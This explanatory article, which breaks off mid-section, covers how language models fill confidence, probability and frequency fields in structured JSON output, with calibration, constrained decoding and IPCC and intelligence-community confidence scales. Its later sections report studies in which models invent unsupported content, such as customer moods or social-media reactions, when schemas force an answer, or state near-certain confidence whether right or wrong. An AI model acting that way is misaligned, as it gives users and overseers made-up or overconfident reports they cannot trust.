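# Contradictory confidence and probability values in language model output: causes, checks and calibration

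## Confidence, probability and frequency fields in language model output

A large language model is a program that continues text by computing which words are likely to come next. Developers build such models into other software, which needs answers in a fixed form, so they ask the model for a record, a structured answer with named fields. The record is usually in JSON, a plain-text notation for names and their values.

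Many records include numbers alongside the answer. *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?* (2025), for instance, prompts the model for an answer and a confidence score between 0 and 100. Other designs include a probability, a frequency such as "3 in 100 deliveries", or all of these. The JSON format does not ensure that these numbers are consistent.

Suppose a buyer's software asks a model whether a supplier will miss a deadline, and gets this back:

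```json
{
  "answer": "no",
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "probability": 0.03,
  "frequency": "1 in 5"
}
```

A second version differs in one word:

```json
{
  "answer": "yes",
  "confidence": 0.95,
  "probability": 0.03,
  "frequency": "1 in 5"
}
```

Both are valid JSON, and their confidence and probability values lie between 0 and 1, as they should. Most people will find the second odder than the first. Whether either contradicts itself depends on what the fields mean, and "confidence" alone has several possible meanings.

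### How a model writes a record

A model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) illustrates this with the phrase "so long and thanks for". The example model assigns a probability to every possible next token, including 0.44 to "all" and 0.33 to "the". If the software picks "all" and adds it to the text, the model computes new probabilities for the token after it, and "the" now has 0.77. These steps repeat until the text is complete.

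A language model generates numbers token by token, as it does words, and no step in that procedure compares 0.95 with the 0.03 that follows.

Without a schema, a model may write a paragraph where the software needs a record, or leave out a field. A schema prevents this by specifying which fields a record must have, their order and their allowed values. OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) describes how the company enforces a schema with constrained decoding. Before the model generates each token, the software sets the probability of every token the schema doesn't allow next to 0. For a schema with a single number field called "value", an opening brace is valid as the first token but not after `{"val`. On OpenAI's own test of schema-following, its model at the time scored 93% with training alone and 100% with constrained decoding added.

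The remaining probabilities must still add up to 1, so the software rescales them. In the notation of *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026), slightly simplified, an allowed token *v* with original probability *p(v)* gets

$$q(v) = \frac{p(v)}{Z}$$

where *Z* is the sum of the original probabilities of all allowed tokens. Say that at the answer field the model gives "no" 0.60 and "yes" 0.15, and spreads the other 0.25 over words like "unlikely" and "probably". If the schema allows only "yes" and "no", *Z* is 0.75, and the two answers end up with 0.80 and 0.20.

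All this guarantees only the form of the record. Anthropic's developer guide, *Structured outputs*, promises the required fields and the right types, and OpenAI's guide, *Structured Outputs*, warns that the output can still contain mistakes. OpenAI also makes every field compulsory, so the model returns a value for each one. A developer can allow empty values, but if the schema requires a confidence, a probability and a frequency without allowing them to be empty, the model will return all three, whether or not anything in the input supports them.

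### What each value means

The *event probability* is the probability that the event asked about happens, or that the statement asked about is true. Here the event is that the supplier misses the deadline. If the "probability" field holds the event probability, it is 0.03 in both versions of the record, because changing the answer does not change the event.

The *correctness probability* is the probability that the model's answer is right. For a yes/no question, it follows from the event probability. The probability that the supplier misses the deadline is 0.03, so the correctness probability is 0.03 if the model answers "yes" and 1 − 0.03 = 0.97 if it answers "no". The event probability is the same for either answer. When the task is to copy a due date out of a contract, there is usually no separate event to ask about, and the correctness probability is the one that matters.

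*Stated confidence* is a confidence that the model writes out as a number or a word, such as the 0.95 in the record. Research papers call it verbalized confidence. The term describes how the value is produced. It doesn't specify what the confidence is in, and neither does a bare field named "confidence", so a careful prompt spells that out. The prompt in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) shows the model a question together with the model's earlier answer, and asks for one of ten phrases, from "No chance" (0.0 to 0.1) to "Almost certain" (0.9 to 1.0). It also specifies that each phrase reflects the probability that the answer is correct, so the stated confidence is an estimate of the correctness probability.

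A model's confidence can be taken from its token probabilities or from a figure or phrase that it writes. According to the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), Kadavath and colleagues used the first method in an early study, measuring confidence by the probability that a model assigned to tokens such as "True". Another group trained GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, to write figures like "61%", and Tian and colleagues simply prompted a model for scores and for phrases like "highly likely".

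Reading confidence off tokens in this way relies on *token probability*, the probability the model assigned to a piece of text when generating it. In the invented numbers above, the token probability of "no" is 0.80 after rescaling. The record does not include this value, so a developer has to request it separately, and the makers of closed models do not always release it. Jurafsky and Martin show how to classify a sentence as positive or negative by comparing the probabilities of those two words as the next token. For longer answers, the survey by Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), *Uncertainty Quantification and Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, gives the usual rule, which is to multiply the probabilities of the tokens. Five tokens at 0.9 each come to 0.59, so an answer can score low merely because it is long.

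In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) argue against reading a figure like the 0.80 as an 80% chance that the supplier delivers on time. They use the example of a biased coin that lands heads 70% of the time. A model trained to predict the next toss correctly as often as possible should answer "heads" every time. The token probability of "heads" is then close to 1 while the event probability is 0.7, and neither number is wrong. Wagner and Abend conclude that anyone who wants the event probability should have the model write it out, though they grant that current models often do this badly.

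Measurements also show that a model's token probabilities can differ from the probabilities it writes. Li, He and Li (2026), in *Beyond Calibration*, put 480 pairs of opposite questions to the model Qwen3.8-27B, asking whether a label applied and whether it did not. The two probabilities in a pair should sum to 1. They summed on average to 0.74 when taken from the first token of the answer and to 1.05 when written in JSON, so the model leaned toward "no" by the first method and toward "yes" by the second. *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026) cites further work suggesting that the two signals influence a model's behaviour independently.

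The digits of a stated confidence have their own token probabilities, which often causes confusion. A model might assign a probability of 0.6 to writing "0.95" and 0.3 to writing "0.9". The 0.6 and 0.3 measure how likely those digits are to come next in the text, not how likely anything is to happen to the delivery.

A *frequency* is how often something happens in a named class of cases. The record doesn't name the class for "1 in 5", so it's unclear whether that figure (20%) conflicts with 0.03. Both numbers may be right if the supplier was late on one in five of its past orders and the goods for this order are already in a truck near the buyer's warehouse. They conflict if "1 in 5" refers only to orders in exactly this situation.

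Last comes *second-order confidence*, which is how sure one is of a probability estimate, as distinct from the estimate itself. One buyer might arrive at 0.03 from long records of similar orders and another from a handful of orders and a hunch. A standard way to write the difference down is a beta distribution, a curve over all the values the probability might have, with two parameters α and β. *Retrieval-Augmented Linguistic Calibration* (2026) uses it for a related purpose, to describe how confident a model's response sounds to different readers. The mean, α/(α+β), gives the typical impression, and the sum α+β expresses how far the readers agree. Carried over to the supplier, α = 3 with β = 97 and α = 0.3 with β = 9.7 both have a mean of 0.03. The standard deviation is about 0.017 in the first case and 0.051 in the second. The event probability is the same for both buyers, and only the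 first has much reason to rely on it. (Wagner and Abend's phrase "second-order prediction" is a different thing: it means having the model write a probability in its output.)

### Coherence and calibration

A set of probabilities is *coherent* if it obeys the rules of probability. Li and colleagues describe a system that, for the same claim, gives "supported" a probability of 0.7 and "not supported" a probability of 0.6. Exactly one of these is true, so the two probabilities should sum to 1. Anyone who treated them as fair prices for two bets, each paying $1 if it won, would spend $1.30 on the pair and get back exactly $1. A reader can see this error without knowing whether the claim was supported.

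*Calibration* is the agreement of stated probabilities with outcomes. When a model is well calibrated, about 80% of the claims it gives 80% are true. Checking calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes, although a single record is enough to show incoherence. If the supplier misses the deadline after a forecast of 0.03, that is little evidence of miscalibration, because a well-calibrated forecaster expects three misses in every hundred such forecasts. Researchers have several metrics for the gap between stated and actual accuracy, all of which are computed over collections of answers.

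A model can pass a coherence test and fail a calibration test. Suppose it always assigns 0.95 to its answer and 0.05 to the negation. The two values sum to 1, so the model is perfectly coherent on these pairs. If only 70% of its answers are right, however, it is badly miscalibrated, because it makes 300 errors in 1,000 answers instead of the 50 implied by a probability of 0.95.

Some language models give extreme values most of the time. When Li and colleagues had Qwen3.8-27B write its probabilities in JSON, 70.1% of the 960 values were 0.95 or 0.05. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that instruction-tuned models with three to nine billion parameters give near-maximum confidence more than 90% of the time when a prompt simply asks for a percentage, whether they are right or wrong.

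Conversely, calibrated answers can contradict each other. Suppose that 20 of 100 orders will arrive late. When asked whether each order will be late, a model answers 0.2 every time, which is calibrated. When asked whether each order will arrive on time, it answers 1.0 for 60 orders, all of which do, and 0.5 for the other 40, half of which do. These answers are also calibrated, but the two probabilities for any one order sum to 1.2 or 0.7 instead of 1. Checking the calibration of each question separately would not reveal this contradiction.

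Coherence and calibration do overlap. Li and colleagues also tested Jev, a commercial model that returns probabilities instead of text, on items where exactly one of three labels applies. The probabilities for the three labels should therefore average one third, but Jev's averaged 0.380, which is incoherent. They were also too high on average, because the true answer to each label question is "yes" one time in three. However, *Sharp and Stable Label-Free Calibration Certificates from Logical Coherence* (2026) reviews earlier ways of measuring incoherence and notes that none of them bounds calibration error in general.

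### Who uses these fields, and what a wrong value costs

The simplest use of confidence fields is in data extraction. A model reads emails or contracts and fills in names, dates and amounts, and a program stores the values marked with high confidence. If a wrong due date is marked 0.95, it goes into the database without anyone checking it.

In forecasting, the field a programmer reads from a record can change the decision. Suppose a missed deadline would cost the buyer $10,000 and a backup order that removes the risk costs $1,000. The backup isn't worth buying at a probability of 0.03, where the expected loss is $300, but it is at "1 in 5", where the expected loss is $2,000. Software that mistook the 0.95 in the same record for the chance of a late delivery would compute an expected loss of $9,500.

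Automated grading uses records too. *Quantifying Consistency in LLM Logical Reasoning via Structural Uncertainty* (2026) has a model check the solution to a problem and return a PASS or FAIL verdict with a "confidence_correct" field. The sample record in the prompt already has the value 0.95 in that field. The grader assigns credit incorrectly if it passes a wrong solution with high confidence or fails a right one.

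Routing uses a confidence value to decide who or what handles a case next. Liu and colleagues describe sending low-confidence answers to people for verification. *Query-Level Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Chen, de Melo and colleagues, 2025) builds a confidence score from the token probability of "Yes", taken before the model answers, and uses it to decide whether to look up documents or pass the question to a larger model. Contradictory probabilities can misdirect cases, and *Do System One Decisions Add Up?* (2026) examines how such contradictions relate to routing errors. Constant values also cause problems. If a company has staff review every answer below 0.90, they review none of the answers from the model that always writes 0.95, and so miss its 300 errors in 1,000. If the company raises the threshold to 0.96, staff must review all 1,000 answers.

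## Deciding whether high confidence beside a low probability is a contradiction

A confidence of 0.95 beside a probability of 0.03 looks like a mistake, and sometimes it is. Saylor Academy's *Looking at the Fine Print*, a commentary on the wording of a US intelligence estimate, points out that people often use "confidence" to mean likelihood, as when a fan is highly confident that New England will win the Super Bowl. Anyone who reads the supplier record that way will think it puts the chance of a late delivery at both 95% and 3%.

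But the 0.95 could instead apply to the model's answer, apply to the 0.03 figure, or describe the evidence behind that figure. Each reading has its own rule for deciding whether the two values contradict each other.

### Confidence that the answer is right

Suppose the field holds the correctness probability, *c*. With *p* as the event probability,

$$c = \begin{cases} 1-p & \text{if the answer is "no"} \\ p & \text{if the answer is "yes"} \end{cases}$$

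If the answer is "no", *c* should be 0.97. The recorded value is 0.95, which is strictly inconsistent because it implies five wrong answers in a hundred rather than three. Rounding is a reasonable explanation for such a small gap, since 0.95 is the multiple of 0.05 nearest to 0.97. If the answer is "yes", *c* should be 0.03. Rounding can't explain a gap of 0.92, so this second version of the record is contradictory.

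A model that picks the likelier of two outcomes must give its answer a probability of at least 0.5. A forecast of "yes" therefore conflicts with a probability of 0.03, even if the record has no confidence field. "Yes" might make sense as a recommendation. If a missed deadline cost the buyer $100,000 and a backup order cost $1,000, ordering the backup would save money on average whenever the probability of a missed deadline was above 0.01, so "yes" could mean "yes, order it".

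The formula also assumes that "no" covers every way of not being late. If the possible answers are "on time", "late" and "cancelled", 1 − *p* is higher than the correctness probability of "on time" because it includes the probability of cancellation.

### Confidence in the estimate

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, lets its authors express high confidence that an event is extremely unlikely. The physical-science volume of its fourth assessment (IPCC, 2007) gives the example of rolling a die twice and getting a six both times. The probability of two sixes is 1/36, or 0.028, which is almost the same as the probability in the record. Someone who has checked that the die is fair can be nearly certain that the probability of two sixes is 1/36.

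The meaning of "high confidence" depends on the exact wording. High confidence that two sixes *will not come up* is a correctness probability, with a value of 35/36, or about 0.97. High confidence that two sixes are *extremely unlikely* is second-order confidence, because it concerns the probability itself. It could be 0.9999 for a die from a casino and much lower for one from a stranger's pocket.

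Second-order confidence, or how sure someone is of an estimate, does not limit *p* or indicate whether it is high or low. The IPCC's other example is high confidence that a tossed coin is about as likely as not to come up heads, a probability of 0.5.

The two buyers who both arrived at 0.03 show what second-order confidence does measure. Their curves, Beta(3, 97) for the one with long records and Beta(0.3, 9.7) for the other, have standard deviations of about 0.017 and 0.051. The buyer with long records can be 95% confident that the probability is below about 0.06. The other buyer can be 95% confident only that it is below about 0.14. So a bare 0.95 is incomplete as a second-order confidence: it needs a range to apply to. (Nor does a model's writing 0.95 in such a field show that its better forecasts get higher values, which takes a test against outcomes.)

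At 0.03, neither buyer should pay for the backup order, so the difference between them may not matter for a single decision. It matters when they learn how further orders turned out. The standard rule for updating a beta distribution adds 1 to α for each late order and 1 to β for each on-time order. After one more late order, the mean rises to 4/101, or 0.04, for the buyer with long records and to 1.3/11, or 0.12, for the other buyer. A $1,000 backup against a $10,000 loss is worth buying when the probability of a late order is above 0.10, so one late delivery changes the second buyer's decision but not the first's.

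### Confidence as strength of evidence

The IPCC at first assigned numbers to both confidence and likelihood. In guidance for its fourth assessment, the IPCC (2005) defined "high confidence" as about an 8 in 10 chance of being correct and "very high confidence" as at least 9 in 10. A separate scale for the likelihood of outcomes defined "very unlikely" as a probability under 10% and "exceptionally unlikely" as under 1%. The 2007 volume added "extremely unlikely", for under 5%.

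Stacking one numerical scale on the other leads to awkward arithmetic. Take "high confidence that the event is extremely unlikely" literally. There is a 0.8 chance that the probability is under 0.05, and for the other 0.2 the reader has no information. The overall probability of the event could then be as high as

$$0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 1 = 0.24$$

which is nearly one in four, for something the authors call extremely unlikely.

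The supplier record has the same difficulty. If 0.95 is the chance that the estimate of 0.03 is right, and we know nothing about the case where it is wrong, the overall probability of a late delivery could be anywhere from 0.0285 to 0.0785. Software that multiplies the two fields gets 0.0285, which assumes that the delivery is certain to be on time whenever the estimate is wrong. If 0.03 is the mean of a curve, as it is for the two buyers, it already includes the doubt and needs no adjustment.

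IPCC authors also used the scales unevenly. According to the IPCC's *Comparison of AR4 and AR5 Approaches*, the working group on physical science mostly used likelihood, a second group mixed likelihood with confidence, and a third described only the amount of evidence and the degree of agreement. According to the website Understanding Uncertainty, the physical scientists' choice between the two scales sometimes looked arbitrary. After reviewing the IPCC's procedures, the InterAcademy Council recommended in August 2010 that authors stop using the confidence scale to assign subjective probabilities to ill-defined outcomes.

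In 2010, the IPCC dropped the numbers from its confidence scale. In *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010) have authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust, based on its type, amount, quality and consistency, and the agreement as low, medium or high. Authors then use both ratings to choose one of five confidence levels, from "very low" to "very high". The same pair of ratings can support different levels, which leaves room for judgment. Mastrandrea and colleagues tell authors and readers not to interpret confidence as a probability.

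They also tell authors to give a likelihood for an event only when confidence is high or very high, and the confidence can then go unstated. Under that rule, every published low probability should be held with at least high confidence.

The IPCC's practice has been looser. *Interpreting the Probabilistic Language in IPCC Reports* (Dethier, 2023) quotes the fifth assessment on climate sensitivity, the warming that would follow a doubling of carbon dioxide. The IPCC called a value below 1°C extremely unlikely with high confidence, and a value above 6°C very unlikely with only medium confidence. Dethier notes that the confidence here appears to qualify the probability claim, not the hypothesis about the climate. In its sixth assessment, the IPCC gave two confidence levels for a single "very likely" range of 2°C to 5°C, high at the lower end and medium at the upper.

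If the record's confidence field describes the strength of the evidence, 0.95 isn't a probability, so it can't contradict 0.03. The number also has no clear meaning. A reader can ask how many past orders the model saw and how reliable the tracking data were, but counting outcomes won't show whether the strength of the evidence was 0.95 or 0.85.

Strength of evidence and second-order confidence are easy to confuse because they usually rise together, but one can be high while the other is low. Ten thousand old delivery records are a lot of evidence, but they leave the probability very uncertain if the supplier changed its carrier yesterday. A single phone call from a driver at the warehouse gate is enough to settle the question, even though it is very little evidence by volume.

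### Keeping the two statements apart

*Analytic Standards* (2015), a directive of the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence known as ICD 203, sets out seven bands of likelihood, from "almost no chance" (1% to 5%) to "almost certain" (95% to 99%). Confidence is separate and concerns the basis for the judgment: its logic, the quantity and quality of the sources, and the analyst's understanding of the topic. To avoid confusion, intelligence analysts must not put a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence.

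An analyst reporting on the supplier could therefore write: "There is almost no chance that the delivery will be late. We have high confidence in this judgment, because the goods are already nearby." The sentence "We have high confidence that there is almost no chance of a late delivery" would break the rule, although it has the same content. A JSON record keeps the values in separate fields, but it usually lacks the "because" clause, from which a reader learns what the confidence refers to.

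Separate sentences did not end the confusion. A National Intelligence University study completed in 2019 (NIU, 2024) traces decades of attempts to resolve it. In 1976 the Defense Intelligence Agency tried using percentages for the probability that a judgment was valid and letters for confidence in the source material, then discontinued the pilot. Senior officials' complaints about confusing confidence statements later led to guidance in 2013 and the rule in the 2015 directive. Agencies were still issuing new instructions in December 2018.

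NIU attributes part of the trouble to the same factors affecting both the probability and the confidence in it. If the buyer learns that the supplier's tracking data are unreliable, the buyer has reason both to raise the 0.03 probability and to trust it less.

In one of the study's two invented examples, analysts judge with moderate confidence that Sylvania will probably invade Freedonia tomorrow, which NIU considers plausible. In the other, they judge with low confidence that Sylvania will almost certainly invade, which NIU calls nonsensical. There is some mathematical support for this. A distribution with a mean of 0.97 can have at most a tenth of its weight below 0.7, so anyone who arrives at 0.97 must already have largely ruled out middling values. Likewise, a distribution with a mean of 0.03 can have at most a tenth of its weight above 0.3.

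The supplier record's confidence of 0.95 beside a probability of 0.03 is therefore unremarkable if confidence refers to the estimate. A low confidence beside 0.03 deserves a second look instead. "Nonsensical" still seems to me too strong as a general description of low-confidence pairs, since the buyer with only a few orders has an estimate of 0.03 and good reason not to rely on it.

### How readers combine a likelihood with a confidence

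Under the IPCC's 2010 guidance, "very unlikely" means a probability of 0% to 10% whatever the confidence level beside it. Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports*, tested whether IPCC authors read it that way. In 2018 they surveyed experts working on the sixth assessment; 346 opened the survey, though many skipped questions. The experts gave the probability range they thought "likely" and "very unlikely" each represented when paired with high and with medium confidence.

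The ranges were about 3.4 percentage points wider with medium confidence than with high confidence, and their ends moved toward 50%. The widening was modest, since the average range was 16 points wide for "very unlikely" and 25 for "likely". The confidence level had a larger effect on agreement with the guidance. For "very unlikely", 42% of the ranges fell within the official range when confidence was high, and 20% when it was medium. For "likely", the figures were 50% and 18%.

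So even people who write these reports let the confidence level change the probability. Janzwood notes in *Confident, likely, or both?* that critics still find the distinctions between the IPCC's scales unclear, and Kause and colleagues cite interviews in which some authors treated confidence and likelihood as interchangeable. Someone who sees low confidence beside 0.03 in a record will probably do as the surveyed experts did and read the 0.03 as closer to 0.5, which counts the doubt twice if the 0.03 already includes it.

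A 2018 proposal in the journal *Climatic Change* relates the two scales by attaching a confidence level to a range of probabilities. On the same evidence, an author can claim a narrow range with lower confidence or a wide one with higher confidence, provided the wide range contains the narrow one. For example, a buyer could have medium confidence that the probability of a late delivery is between 0.02 and 0.04, and high confidence that it is between 0 and 0.10. Medium confidence in 0.02 to 0.04 would contradict high confidence in 0.10 to 0.20. The Beta(3, 97) curve follows the same pattern, with 88% of its probability below 0.05 and 95% below about 0.06.

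This proposal is compatible with the survey by Kause and colleagues, although they see a contrast between the two. In the proposal, wider ranges go with higher confidence because an author with fixed evidence can be more confident in a less precise claim. The experts in the survey were interpreting a fixed phrase, and they gave wider ranges when the stated confidence was lower because they took "medium confidence" as a sign of thinner evidence.

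### When a frequency must equal the probability

The record's third number, "1 in 5", must equal the event probability if this order belongs to the class of cases the frequency describes and nothing else known about the order sets it apart from that class. Both conditions hold for two rolls of a fair die. In the long run, one pair of rolls in 36 gives two sixes, so the probability of two sixes on the next pair is 1/36.

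The link no longer holds once further information is available. Suppose that 20 of the supplier's last 100 orders were late. The goods for 67 of those orders were in a truck near the warehouse the day before the deadline, and only 2 of them arrived late, while 18 of the other 33 were late.

| Goods on the day before the deadline | Orders | Late | Share late |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a truck near the warehouse | 67 | 2 | 0.03 |
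| Elsewhere | 33 | 18 | 0.55 |
| All orders | 100 | 20 | 0.20 |

For an order already in a truck nearby, 0.03 and "1 in 5" are therefore both right. If the model has no information about where the goods are, there is no basis for a figure other than 0.20.

A batch of records can show which situation applies when a single record can't. Across the whole class, the event probabilities must average to the frequency. Here, 67 orders at 0.03 and 33 at 0.55 average about 0.20. If a model gave 0.03 for all 100 orders but reported a frequency of 1 in 5, its outputs would be contradictory.

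Sample size also matters. "1 in 5" could mean 20 late orders out of 100 or one late order out of five. If each order's true probability of being late is 0.03 and the orders are independent, at least one of five will be late about 14% of the time. One late order in five is therefore weak evidence against 0.03, whereas 20 late out of 100 orders of the same kind would be overwhelming evidence.

Some percentages that look like the probability of an event are frequencies within a class of other things. Dethier shows that the IPCC takes many of its likelihoods from statistical confidence intervals. In the long run, 90% of the intervals that scientists calculate by a 90% method contain the true value, so the 90% is a frequency among intervals rather than climates. Other IPCC likelihoods come from Bayesian methods, which give a probability for the hypothesis itself. Dethier concludes that neither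 interpretation fits all the IPCC's likelihoods.

### Verdicts on the two records

The table applies these rules to both versions of the supplier record, assuming that the answer is a forecast and that 0.03 is the probability of a missed deadline. A program can check the first row once the schema defines "confidence".

| What the value means | Rule | Answer "no" | Answer "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
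| Confidence 0.95 as correctness probability | Equals 1 − *p* for "no" and *p* for "yes" | Consistent, if a gap of 0.02 counts as rounding | Contradiction: the value should be 0.03 |
| Confidence 0.95 as second-order confidence | Puts no limit on *p*, and needs a range to be complete | Consistent | No conflict between 0.95 and 0.03, but "yes" conflicts with 0.03 |
| Confidence 0.95 as strength of evidence | Not a probability, so no arithmetic rule applies | Consistent, though the number has no clear meaning | No conflict between 0.95 and 0.03, but "yes" conflicts with 0.03 |
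| Frequency "1 in 5" | Equals *p* for the same class of cases with no further information | Undecided until the record names the class | Undecided until the record names the class |

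## Why a model's numbers disagree with one another

If a schema defines confidence as the probability that the answer is correct, a forecast of "yes" with a confidence of 0.95 and an event probability of 0.03 contradicts itself. A model can write such a forecast because it generates each value as a continuation of the text so far. Contradictions become more likely when a field requires a number that the model has no basis for. They may also become more likely because different confidence values come from different computations inside the model. Experiments support some of these explanations better than others, and few have used records with several numeric fields.

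### Each field continues the text before it

In the supplier record, the model writes the answer first, then a confidence that depends on the answer, then a probability that depends on both. Let *a* be the answer, *c* the written confidence and *r* the written probability. For a given prompt, the chance of getting a particular record is

$$P(a, c, r) = P(a)\,P(c \mid a)\,P(r \mid a, c)$$

This equation puts no limits on how the values relate. It holds whether a model that has written "yes" and 0.95 nearly always continues with 0.95 or with 0.03. The model can use the earlier fields when it reaches the later ones, and training on consistent text probably encourages that, but no step of generation requires the values to agree.

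How a particular contradiction comes about takes more guesswork. In the earlier example, the model gave "no" a token probability of 0.80 and "yes" 0.20. Software that picks tokens at random in proportion to their probabilities will write "yes" in one record out of five. At the confidence field, the model may then write 0.95 out of habit, like the overconfident models in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*. At the probability field, the delivery data in the prompt point to 0.03. Each value is a likely continuation of the text before it, yet the finished record contradicts itself. (A preference for round numbers can separate two fields by a few hundredths, but not by 0.92.)

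This explanation is an inference, but one part of it has experimental support. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026), models were more confident in answers that appeared as their own than in answers that appeared to come from the user. For one group of wrong answers, confidence was close to 0 when the user supplied them and as high as 60% when the model did. So once "yes" appears as the model's own answer, its confidence may rise while the event probability still reflects the evidence.

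### A required number leaves no room for "I don't know"

If the prompt contains nothing useful about the supplier, a model might put nearly all its probability at the confidence field on declining to answer. If the schema allows only numbers, constrained decoding sets the probability of declining to 0 and rescales the rest to sum to 1. The table uses invented values and treats each number as a single token.

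| Next text | Original probability | After masking and rescaling |
|---|---|---|
| "unknown", null and similar | 0.980 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.014 | 0.70 |
| 0.90 | 0.004 | 0.20 |
| 0.50 | 0.002 | 0.10 |

The allowed numbers had a total probability of 0.02, so rescaling multiplies each one's probability by 50. The record will most likely show 0.95, and it will look the same as a record from a model that gave 0.95 a probability of 0.70 before rescaling. *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026) calls the total probability of the allowed tokens, here 0.02, the feasible mass. In that paper's toy JSON example, the feasible mass stays below 0.53 throughout and is near zero for the early tokens.

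Masking can also cut off a qualification. Suppose a field allows only "high" and "not known", and the model starts its answer with each of them half the time. Without masking, it would stop after "high" in 10% of cases and otherwise add "if the tracking data are right". It would stop after "not known" in 90% of cases. "High" would therefore make up 10% of the unmasked answers that fit the schema (0.05 out of 0.50). Constrained decoding blocks the qualification only after the model has written "high", so "high" appears in 50% of the records. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) states the general rule that sampling with masks is not the same as sampling without them and keeping only the outputs that fit the grammar.

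*Constrained Decoding* (2026) finds that constrained decoding generally improves answers when the prompt, expected format and reasoning are held fixed, because it removes invalid outputs and shifts their probability to valid ones. However, constrained decoding causes problems when it removes the honest answer.

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured this for models that have to choose one of ten software tools, or "None" if no tool fits. The grammar always allowed "None", but constrained decoding still made the models worse at declining in four of six combinations of model size and language, by 29.5 percentage points in the worst case, and clearly better in none. The mask did not cause every loss. For the smallest model in Korean, limiting the answer to one line caused a loss of 20.0 points, and adding the grammar restored 19.5. The loss on an item was unrelated to the amount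 of probability the mask removed until that amount passed about 0.48, and strongly related to it after that. The 0.98 in the table is far above that point, although Lee's models had at most four billion parameters and chose among names, not numbers.

A schema can also lead a model to invent an answer without any masking. *PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) kept the input and the question fixed and changed only the output format. One input was a social-media post with 12,400 likes and no visible replies, and the question was how people had reacted. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 invented a reaction in 1 of 40 trials when it answered in prose, in none when the JSON fields accepted "insufficient_evidence", and in all 40 when the fields were required and had no such value. The prompt asked for this last format but nothing enforced it, so the model could have refused, as Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 did every time.

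Usman then applied masking to five open-weight models, which invented a reaction in 98% to 100% of trials. Adding "insufficient_evidence" to the grammar didn't help. All five models had already invented a reaction in at least 82% of their prose answers, so masking couldn't raise the rate much. GPT-5.5's change from one trial in 40 to all 40 is therefore better evidence that the format causes the invention.

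The same experiments produced records whose fields conflict. On support tickets for calls that nobody had transcribed, GPT-5.5 filled in the customer's mood in 20 of 20 records, for example as "frustrated", but wrote in the field for a representative quote that no quote was available. Each record described a mood while indicating that there was nothing to judge it from. The model could admit ignorance in the text field but not in the mood field, which had a fixed list of values. A required number also leaves no room to admit ignorance, though Usman didn't test numbers.

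A model's expressed confidence can depend on the answer format. In *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence*, Mazzaccara, Bertolazzi and Bernardi (2026) gave 450 short stories to the small model Qwen3-4B, 300 of which left a question open. In one, a stamp is in a yellow, white or black case, and it is not in the black one, so it may or may not be in the yellow one. The model expressed false certainty on 14% of the open questions when it could use words such as "might", on 27% when the alternative was "I don't know", and on 80% when it had to give a score from 1 to 5.

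The 80% figure is hard to interpret. Only a 5 counted as certain, and the model gave its score without first writing an answer, so a 5 could mean "I am certain that the story doesn't settle this". Masking did not cause the result, because the model gave "5" an average probability of 0.95 in the cases that counted as errors. Mazzaccara and colleagues acknowledge that the figure might be lower with larger models or step-by-step reasoning.

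### Token probabilities describe responses, not events

Some software adds the token probability of the answer to the record as one more confidence value. The biased coin from Wagner and Abend shows why this value can differ from the event probability. If the coin lands heads 70% of the time and a model answers "heads" with probability *q*, the model's expected accuracy is

$$0.7q + 0.3(1-q) = 0.3 + 0.4q$$

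Answering "heads" 70% of the time therefore gives an accuracy of 58%, against 70% for answering "heads" every time.

How close *q* comes to 1 depends on the stage of training. During pretraining, a model learns to match the frequencies in its training text, so *q* would approach 0.7 if the text faithfully reported coin tosses. Later training rewards individual responses, usually with a penalty for moving far from the pretrained model. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and the penalty has weight β, the best *q* satisfies

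$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{0.7}{0.3}\, e^{(0.7-0.3)/\beta}$$

With β = 0.1, *q* is 0.992. A heavier penalty would keep it closer to 0.7.

Wagner and Abend say that the token probability matches the event probability only if the model's estimate is correct and the model picks its answers at random in proportion to that estimate, which is a poor way to be accurate. Pretraining frequencies can also be misleading. Language models tend to describe bananas as green, presumably because people seldom mention the colour of a yellow one. Models also divide probability among different wordings of the same answer, such as "heads" and "the coin landed on heads".

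Wagner and Abend recommend having the model write the probability out. This avoids the conflict with accuracy, because if a coin has a 70% chance of landing heads, "0.7" is the accurate answer to how likely heads is. A model can therefore assign a token probability of 0.99 to "no" when asked whether a delivery will be late, and also write that the probability of a late delivery is 0.2, without contradiction.

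Token probabilities can still be useful even though the two numbers needn't match. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions and found that its token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones well. The AUROC, which is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, was 0.90 (guessing would give 0.5). But the raw values were far too extreme. The researchers had to divide the scores behind the probabilities by 4.1 to bring them into line with accuracy. With two options, that would turn 0.99 into 0.75.

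### Why reasoning makes token probabilities more extreme

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. By the time such a model reaches the answer field, the text may already include "so the delivery will be on time", and "no" is then an almost certain continuation. The token probability at that point measures how well the answer fits the reasoning just written. To find how likely the model was to answer "no" before it started, one has to average over every line of reasoning *R* that it might have written for the prompt *x*:

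$$P(\text{no} \mid x) = \sum_R P(R \mid x)\, P(\text{no} \mid x, R)$$

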